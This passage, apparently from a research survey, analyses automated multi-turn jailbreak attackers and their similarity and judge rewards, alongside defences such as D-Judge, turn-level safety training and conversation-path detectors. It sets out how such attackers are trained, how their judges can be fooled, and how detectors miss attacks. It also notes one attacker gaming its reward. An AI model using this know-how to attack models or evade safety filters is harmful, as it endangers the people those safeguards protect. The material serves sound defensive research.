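The refusal in the table repeats most of the goal's words, while "It's a heron" repeats none. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) warns that a model trained to match paraphrases may not place a question near its correct long answer, because their wording differs so much.

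Embeddings can also miss a reversal of meaning. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a safety check from a working AI system. The check compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags the rewrite if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96.

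A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because the harmful rewrites scored from 0.83 to almost 1 and the faithful ones from 0.87 to 0.99. Changing one word can reverse an instruction, while a faithful restatement may change nearly every word. In Frias's test pairs, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%.

Some embedding models do register the reversal. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original. The two best of nine model configurations separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random reversal and a random paraphrase in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sets were small and one person labelled them, but the results suggest that the information is often present in the embedding and that differences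 in wording mask it.

Frias studied instructions, so applying the result to refusals is an inference. Yang and colleagues remarked that a refusal may lower similarity to the goal. A stock reply such as "I can't help with that" probably does, but one that names the bird and the lamp could raise it. Chain of Attack might then count the refusal as progress and move on to the next turn.

### The same subject with a different purpose

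The account of birds on Roman lamps is on the right subject but doesn't answer the quiz. Similarly, in a real safety test, advice on preventing a crime may resemble instructions for committing it.

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested how well embeddings distinguish purpose from subject by using them to retrieve arguments for or against a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best model they tried, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but on the wrong side of it.

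Training on examples of this mistake reduced the error to 2%. However, on another test set, the share of arguments that took the requested side but concerned a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. An encoder trained to recognise an attacker's purpose might likewise become worse at recognising the subject, and in a drift detector that loss would outweigh the gain.

Embeddings have a similar weakness with implied meaning. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested 14 embedding models on seven datasets covering hints, unstated assumptions, political stance and social bias. A simple method based on which words appear in a text averaged 62.2% accuracy. Small and medium-sized encoders averaged 64.8% to 69.8%, and the best model, built on a large language model, reached 75.2%. TROJail's default encoder, MiniLMv2, is small, so it may score closer to the bottom of this range.

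None of these tests used adversarial conversations. Measuring how often the problem occurs in them would require labeling replies by purpose and comparing those labels with the replies' similarity scores.

### A useful sentence in a long answer

A reply that covers several subjects still gets only one vector, which is a compromise between them.

Suppose the goal and the sentence naming the heron both have the vector (1, 0), and every sentence about the rest of the gallery has the vector (0, 1). A reply with one sentence of each kind averages to (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the goal. With three gallery sentences instead of one, the average is (0.25, 0.75) and the similarity falls to 0.32, even though the attacker has learned the answer in both cases.

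Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, proved a general version of this. If a text's vector is the average of *k* sentence vectors of length 1, then:

average distance from sentence to text = 1 − √(1 − (*k* − 1)/*k* × average distance between sentences)

In this example, a text's embedding is the average of its sentence embeddings, and distance is 1 minus the cosine. For ten closely related sentences with an average distance of 0.2 between them, the average distance to the whole text is 0.09. For ten varied sentences with an average distance of 0.8, it is 0.47. Real encoders process the text as a whole instead of averaging finished sentence vectors, but in tests on scientific papers, Gao and colleagues also found that more varied sentences lay further from the text's embedding. They argue that mixed content causes more problems than length.

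A sentence's position also affects the similarity score. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) found in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* that embeddings give extra weight to the beginning of a text. Adding irrelevant text at the start, or removing text there, reduced similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than doing so at the end. Some encoders also have short input limits. One used in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) takes at most 128 tokens, fewer than most of the news articles in that study contain. If a program cuts off the excess, text past the limit has no effect on the score.

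Dilution may be why Xiong and colleagues found lower similarity in the final replies of longer conversations. Harder goals could also explain this, since they may take more turns and produce less direct answers.

### The same score from different encoders

Greater length can also raise similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to a common length, which they varied from 10 to 150 words. As the length increased, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.45 to 0.61 with the encoder BGE but stayed between 0.13 and 0.15 with mpnet. They compared comments of equal length, whereas a drift check during an attack compares a short goal with a reply of any length, so the size of the effect may differ.

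Not every study finds a length effect. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) checked each number in the embeddings of 4,410 examples and found no correlation with length strong enough to change cosine similarity much. This test could miss many weak correlations that add up, and it used a different encoder, so this result and the earlier finding of a length effect can both be right.

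The same similarity score can also mean different things with different encoders. Liu and Shu found that random pairs of comments had an average similarity of 0.11 with mpnet, 0.52 with BGE and 0.92 with DeBERTa, a model not trained to compare sentences. A score of 0.5 could therefore indicate a related reply with mpnet but an unrelated one with BGE.

This matters for TROJail's reward, which multiplies similarity by *t* / *T*. An irrelevant reply on the last turn would earn 0.52 with BGE's average for unrelated comments and 0.11 with mpnet's. A relevant reply with a similarity of 0.8 on turn two of five would earn only 0.32. TRACE handles the problem better because it takes its similarity floors from successful attacks, so an encoder that scores everything high also produces higher floors.

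### An early turn that prepares the next

The chatbot's remark about case four shows the attacker which lamp to ask about. The remark has low similarity to the goal because it doesn't mention a bird, and a better encoder might not change that. The remark's usefulness depends on the attacker's next question, which is in neither the goal nor the reply.

There is evidence that embeddings of an unfinished attack help predict its outcome, but only slightly. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) generated 7,525 conversations with the Crescendo attack and treated each as a path through embedding space. They measured features such as the path's length and directness, then trained classifiers to predict whether the attack succeeded.

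The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991, but mostly by detecting the number of turns. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the eight-turn limit. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. A simple encoding based on word counts did as well as a large embedding model. Predictions stayed above chance even with only the first two turns.

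These experiments measured the shape of the path, not its distance from the goal, so they don't directly test similarity as a reward. They do show how easily we can mistake the number of turns for information about meaning. A more direct test could measure how similar the replies were to the goal at the turns that TRACE's deletion method identifies as critical. If many scored low, a similarity reward would discourage turns that the attack needed.

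### What an attacker could learn from similarity alone

An attacker rewarded only for similarity could score well without obtaining the answer. It could learn to ask the museum chatbot to repeat the quiz question, or to ask for the answer directly and get refusals that restate the request.

Suppose GRPO compares four attempts using only the similarity of the last reply:

| Last reply | Similarity | Advantage |
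|---|---|---|
| Repeats the quiz question | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Refuses and restates the request | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Mentions the heron in a long guide | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| Explains bronze casting | 0.30 | −1.25 |

Training an attacker on similarity alone would discourage drift into bronze casting, as intended, but it would also discourage the only successful attempt. This is a prediction, since none of the attackers in the earlier sections is trained this way. There is a close precedent, however, in SEMA, whose attacker learned to ask harmless questions under the non-refusal reward.

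Other signals can limit the effect of these errors. An outcome reward from a judge that is given the goal, as in TROJail, is higher for the reply with the heron than for the repeated question. Crediting a turn for later replies can raise the reward for preparatory questions whose own replies score low.

A refusal check is less effective if it is only added to the similarity reward. In TROJail, a refusal gets 0 from the refusal term but keeps its similarity reward. Multiplying the similarity reward by 0 for refusals would fix this, much as SEMA's alignment score limits its whole reward. TRACE's relevance penalty also doesn't reward refusals that echo the request, because it applies to the attacker's questions and not to the replies.

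### Embeddings or a language-model judge

Whether a language-model judge is worth using at every turn depends on its cost, its consistency and how easily an attacker can fool it.

Embeddings are almost certainly cheaper than judges. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026), which uses cosine similarity to detect hidden instructions in prompts, describes the approach as much more lightweight than the alternatives. But judges can be cheap too. SEMA's evaluator cost about a twentieth of a cent per final reply. At the same price per reply, scoring all seven turns would have raised the bill for the main training run from about $19 to around $134.

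Using similarity in TROJail doesn't avoid the cost of a judge, because the refusal term already needs a HarmBench classifier score for every reply that isn't a refusal. The case for adding similarity is therefore that it provides different information from the classifier.

Embedding scores are also more repeatable. The same encoder normally gives the same text the same score, whereas Crescendo's judge reversed about one in six of its acceptances on a second reading. But an encoder can repeatedly give a refusal a score of 0.90, and another encoder may give the same refusal a very different score.

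Judges seem to agree fairly well on clear cases. Owiredu-Ashley had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 rate replies from 1 to 5 in 15 adversarial conversations. All three accepted the same four successes. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, where a 2 meant that it acknowledged the subject or offered alternatives. A refusal that repeats the museum's question could get either score, but both count as refusals. With an embedding, repeating the question could move the reply from the bottom of the scale to near the top.

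A judge's instructions affect its verdicts. Xiong and colleagues compared several classifiers with GPT-4o on 100 replies from each of three collections of goals. The HarmBench classifier, which checks the reply against the goal, agreed with GPT-4o on 82% to 95% of replies. Llama Guard 3, which only checks for harmful content, agreed on 62% to 78%. GPT-4o can also be wrong, so these rates don't show how accurate the classifiers are.

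Outside adversarial testing, *ConvoDrift* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with human raters on whether the tone of a conversation had changed. They agreed strongly (Cohen's kappa was 0.888), but a change of tone may be easier to recognise than a departure from a hidden goal. Dongre and colleagues tracked ordinary conversations with both similarity and a language-model judge. Both measures stayed stable or improved slightly over the turns, which doesn't show whether they would flag the same replies as drift.

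Attackers can exploit both embedding similarity and judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that judges become less reliable when the attack, the target model or the data changes, and that some apparently stronger attacks may just be better at exploiting the judge. Similarity is probably easier to exploit, because repeating the goal is enough, whereas a good judge should detect that the reply contains no answer. I know of no experiment that trained the same attacker with each signal and compared how often it exploited them.

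The evidence is discouraging for models that read two texts together but only output a score. Sparacino and colleagues added one to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and the share of wrong-side arguments fell only from 39.7% to 38.5%. Frias tried a natural language inference model, the type DialTree uses as its topic filter. The model's AUROC was 0.83 on the original set of rewrites but 0.53, close to guessing, on a separately written set.

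A fair comparison of embeddings and judges as measures of drift would start with replies elicited by many attackers, with people labeling each one as a refusal, an off-topic reply, useful preparation or an answer. Researchers could then score the same replies with both methods, comparing only replies that are similar in length and in how much of the goal's wording they repeat. Otherwise, an encoder could look good only because the successful replies in the sample repeated the question.

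## What the guidance signal offers defenders: D-Judge and turn-level safety training

A misleading score wastes a safety team's time because it can lead the attacker off topic, such as to questions about bronzes. Someone defending a model against a real attacker can exploit the same weakness. The attacker usually can't see inside the target model, so its judge must rely on the target's replies, which the defender controls.

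### Rewriting replies to mislead the attacker's judge

*D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a defence built on this idea. D-Judge is a small language model that sits between the target and the user. It rewrites every reply to sound more harmful while keeping the meaning, so the attacker's judge overrates its harmfulness.

D-Judge deliberately causes drift by making replies sound more cooperative without revealing anything more. Suppose the museum chatbot replies, "Some visitors look for the answer in the Roman gallery." D-Judge changes this to "Look for the answer in the Roman gallery." If the judge gives the new version the top score, the attacker stops without having learned about the heron. If the score is too high but below the top, the attacker builds its next question on a reply that didn't help it.

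An inflated score also makes later turns harder for the attacker. The attackers in these tests normally move on only when a reply beats the best score so far, and otherwise keep revising the same turn. Rewriting only the first reply lowered X-Teaming's success rate.

To train the rewriter, Gong and colleagues collected about 18,000 moderately harmful replies and had a language model write milder and stronger versions of each. Llama Guard estimated how likely each version was to be unsafe. They first trained the rewriter to turn milder versions into stronger ones, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of rewrites to make it favour the one Llama Guard rated more unsafe. The training uses rankings because a defender doesn't know which judge an attacker will use, and judges score on different scales.

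A second model checks that the original and the rewrite each imply the other. If they don't, D-Judge tries again, up to five times. Human raters reviewed a sample of 100 rewrites and found that 90% of those that passed the check gave as much usable information as the original.

### Results against five attacks

Gong and colleagues tested D-Judge with GPT-4o as the target and 159 HarmBench goals. They scored the target's original reply at the point where the attack ended, so D-Judge couldn't mislead the final evaluation. Qwen3Guard, which blocks exchanges it classifies as unsafe, had the best average among the existing defences they compared:

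| Attack | No defence | Qwen3Guard | D-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 54.7% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 54.1% | 6.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 20.1% | 2.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 24.1% | 15.1% | 5.0% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 58.0% | 17.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 40.4% | 8.6% |

These reductions are large, but the set-up favours D-Judge. To standardise the comparison, Gong and colleagues gave all five attacks the same control system, guided by a judge's scores. The original Chain of Attack chose its moves by embedding similarity and used a judge only to decide when to stop, so D-Judge might disrupt it less.

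D-Judge's effect also depends on which judge the attacker uses. In another test, it cut X-Teaming's success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when GPT-4o was the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% when GPT-5.4 was, which may be because a stronger judge is better at ignoring tone.

Gong and colleagues tested two ways X-Teaming could adapt to D-Judge. Warning the attacker's judge that replies might be rewritten left the success rate at 17.0%. Letting the attacker continue after a top score raised it to 30.8%, so about a quarter of D-Judge's effect on X-Teaming came from making the attack stop too soon. Both adaptations are fairly simple, and a harder test would let the attacker train its judge on rewritten replies.

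D-Judge could also mislead honest testers. An outside safety team that relied on an in-loop judge would probably record false successes and conclude that the model was weaker than it is. The team would need access to the original replies to avoid this error.

### Why it can't stop a plan written in advance

D-Judge rewrites the chatbot's replies without withholding anything, so if the chatbot names the heron, the rewritten reply names it too. The defence works only by leading the attacker away before the chatbot names it. It can't do this with an open-loop attacker such as SEMA, whose questions don't depend on the replies.

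D-Judge could interfere with SEMA's training if the attacker trained against the defended model, because the training scores depend on that model's replies. But an attacker can train on another model and send the finished plan to the defended one. Gong and colleagues concede that D-Judge is unlikely to work against attacks prepared elsewhere. They didn't test intermediate cases such as SEMA-Auto, which reads replies but uses no judge during the attack.

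### What ordinary users would notice

D-Judge doesn't try to identify attackers, so it rewrites the replies to all users. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, GPT-4's score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, with some of the largest drops in writing and the humanities. A language model scores that test, and D-Judge may have misled that model as well. On IFEval, which checks whether replies follow instructions such as a required format, the results barely changed.

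Neither test shows whether the replies remain appropriately cautious. In one published example, the original reply explains that some people pirate copyrighted material and may face fines or prison. The rewrite tells the reader to pirate such material and accept those consequences, yet it passed the check for equal meaning. In medical or legal advice, dropping a "may" or a "some people" could do real harm.

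The rewriting would also add about 2.4 seconds to a 300-token answer, based on the reported 5.4 milliseconds per token and 1.5 attempts per ordinary reply.

### Turning successful attacks into safety training

Training the target itself avoids rewriting everyone's replies. He and colleagues reused TRACE's successful attacks for this, starting with the turns that its deletion test had marked as critical. They sorted these turns into two groups:

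- **Latent-risk turns** got a harmless reply that nevertheless helped the attack succeed, such as the chatbot's description of the lamp.
- **Direct-harm turns** got a harmful reply. This group also includes the last turn of each attack, where the chatbot names the heron.

A language model then wrote a better reply for each turn. For latent-risk turns, the new reply still helped but set limits on how the information should be used and warned about misuse. For direct-harm turns, it refused or offered a safe alternative. DPO then trained the target model to prefer the new replies to the originals.

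He and colleagues compared the results on Qwen2.5-7B with two earlier sets of safety training data, SafeMT and MUSE-D. The first three columns show attack success rates, and GPQA is a test of graduate-level science questions:

| Safety training | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | TRACE | Average | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.17% | 51.57% | 87.84% | 58.63% | 0.342 |
| SafeMT | 3.14% | 9.43% | 28.30% | 13.62% | 0.326 |
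| MUSE-D | 30.81% | 6.28% | 50.94% | 29.34% | 0.328 |
| TRACE data without latent-risk turns | 17.61% | 1.26% | 10.06% | 9.64% | 0.320 |
| All TRACE data | 15.72% | 1.89% | 9.43% | 9.01% | 0.356 |

The published average of 58.63% seems to be a mistake, because the three figures in that row average 62.19%. Either way, training on the full data reduced the average to 9.01%.

The latent-risk turns account for almost none of this reduction. Without them, the average was 9.64%, a difference of 0.63 points, or about 1% of the total. If each attack used 159 goals, the difference is three conversations out of 477. He and colleagues credit these turns with enabling earlier intervention, but the difference is too small to support that claim.

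The case for latent-risk turns depends more on GPQA, where accuracy was 0.356 with them and 0.320 without. On the main set of 448 questions, this difference would be about 16 correct answers, which could still be chance, and the rise from the original 0.342 would be about six. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 0.865 to 0.845.

Teaching the chatbot to describe the lamp with a caution, instead of refusing, should make it less likely to refuse ordinary visitors' requests. That may be the training's main benefit, though these tests don't measure it. He and colleagues say their method avoids unnecessary refusals, but their comparison doesn't include harmless requests that resemble attacks.

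The low success rates may also not last. An attacker that trains against the newly defended model could find other weaknesses, as SEMA-Auto did when it trained against resistant models.

### Detecting an attack from the path of a conversation

A defender can also watch for conversations that move towards a harmful subject. This is harder than keeping an attacker on topic, because the attacker knows the goal and the defender doesn't. Without a goal to compare against, a program can measure how far the conversation has moved from its start, but legitimate conversations also change subject. A visitor who asks about the quiz, then the lamp and then herons for a school project raises the same subjects as the attacker.

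Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested whether embedding distance from the start of a conversation can distinguish attacks from harmless conversations. They generated eight-turn attacks and paired them with harmless conversations on the same topics. The distance measure had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. With a threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged about 80 of the 120 harmless test conversations.

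A trained model that also tracked sensitive details and weakening refusals flagged only about one of the 120. But the conversations came from templates, which may have made the attacks easy to recognise. A version designed to rely less on the type of attack flagged 29% of the harmless conversations.

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a recurrent network, which updates a summary of the conversation after each turn. The network caught 83% of 210 attacks, and 86% of its alarms were correct. That implies about 28 false alarms in 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%.

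That rate would be a problem in ordinary use, where attacks are much rarer than in the test. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, then among 100,000 conversations DeepContext would catch about 83 of the 100 attacks and raise around 3,500 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 43 would be real. A service could reasonably use such an alarm to trigger a closer check, but not to ban a user.

The false alarm rate also depends heavily on which harmless conversations the testers use. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that looks for a pattern unsafe requests produce in a model's gradients, the signals used to adjust its parameters in training. At one threshold, it flagged 8.7% of generated harmless conversations but 90.9% of real chatbot conversations from WildChat. Some WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates,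 so not every alarm was false. When the detector processed three turns at a time, it also gave successful Crescendo attacks lower suspicion scores, on average, than ordinary conversations.

Testing on natural conversations can also make a detector seem more accurate than it is. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations (2026)* points out that safe conversations rarely have the structure of an attack, so its benchmark adds harmless ones that grow longer, change topic and become more complex. The school project would be a good test case.

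*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers a way to choose the threshold using known attacks. Conf-Guard stops a conversation when a running score crosses the threshold. To stop a share γ of new attacks, the threshold must be set so that Conf-Guard stops at least (*n* + 1)γ of the *n* known attacks in time. For 60 known attacks and a target of 90%, that is 61 × 0.9 = 54.9, so it must stop at least 55. Conf-Guard will then stop a new attack with at least 90% probability, provided the attack comes from the same mix as the known ones.

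The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a system that stopped every conversation immediately would satisfy it. When the researchers allowed a 5% false-alarm rate and used a target that complied readily, Conf-Guard missed 3.4% and 12.5% of attacks in two generated test sets, but 47.2% in a set with human-written attacks and real harmless conversations. Its score also depends mostly on the current turn, so these results provide little evidence about whether tracking a conversation's path helps.

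In the D-Judge comparison, two detectors that use conversation history lowered average attack success from 58.3% to only 50.2% and 54.2%. Qwen3Guard, which classified each exchange separately, lowered it more. An attacker that stays close to its goal throughout, as SEMA tends to, may also produce little drift to detect.

The target model can instead consider how the conversation has developed before it replies. *TRACE* (2026) describes an unrelated defence that shares the name TRACE. It trains a model to weigh harmless and adversarial explanations of a conversation and then answer, answer cautiously or decline. Average attack success fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. The training data include 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, to discourage needless refusals.

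### Who benefits from a better attacker

An attacker that stays on topic gives a safety team more useful results, because its failures are more likely to reflect the target's resistance. It is also more useful to someone who wants the harmful answer, and it needs little expertise or equipment once the code is public. He and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter attacker in about four hours on four A100 graphics processors. A version trained on two open-weight models succeeded on 74.8% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, a model it had never trained against.

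He and colleagues justify the work as a way to find weaknesses and produce data for defences. They promise to release materials only for controlled research and to redact or restrict highly actionable details, although their abstract links to a GitHub code repository. Zhang and colleagues, who built Conf-Guard, acknowledge that others could misuse the automated attacker they made to test it. They argue that the attacker uses no new strategies and that testing defences properly requires realistic attacks.

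Gong and colleagues also published their code, arguing that the benefits of open study outweigh the risk of misuse. Even their defence could be misused, because its training data include rewrites that make replies look less harmful to Llama Guard, and a model trained on those could help harmful text get past a safety filter.

The safety training results give some support to the argument that defenders need strong attackers. Training on SafeMT, which uses data from the older ActorAttack, reduced average attack success to 13.62%, not far from the 9.01% with TRACE's data. The gap was largest against TRACE itself, which succeeded 28.30% of the time after SafeMT training and 9.43% after training on its own data. If attackers this strong are likely to become available anyway, developers have good reason to train against them now.

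That is a reason to build such attackers, but not necessarily to publish them. A developer can train a model on the corrected replies without having the attacker, so researchers could share that data more widely than the attacker's code or parameters. However, withholding the attacker would make it harder for outsiders to check the results or test other models. Publishing an attacker is riskiest for open-weight models, because their developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.
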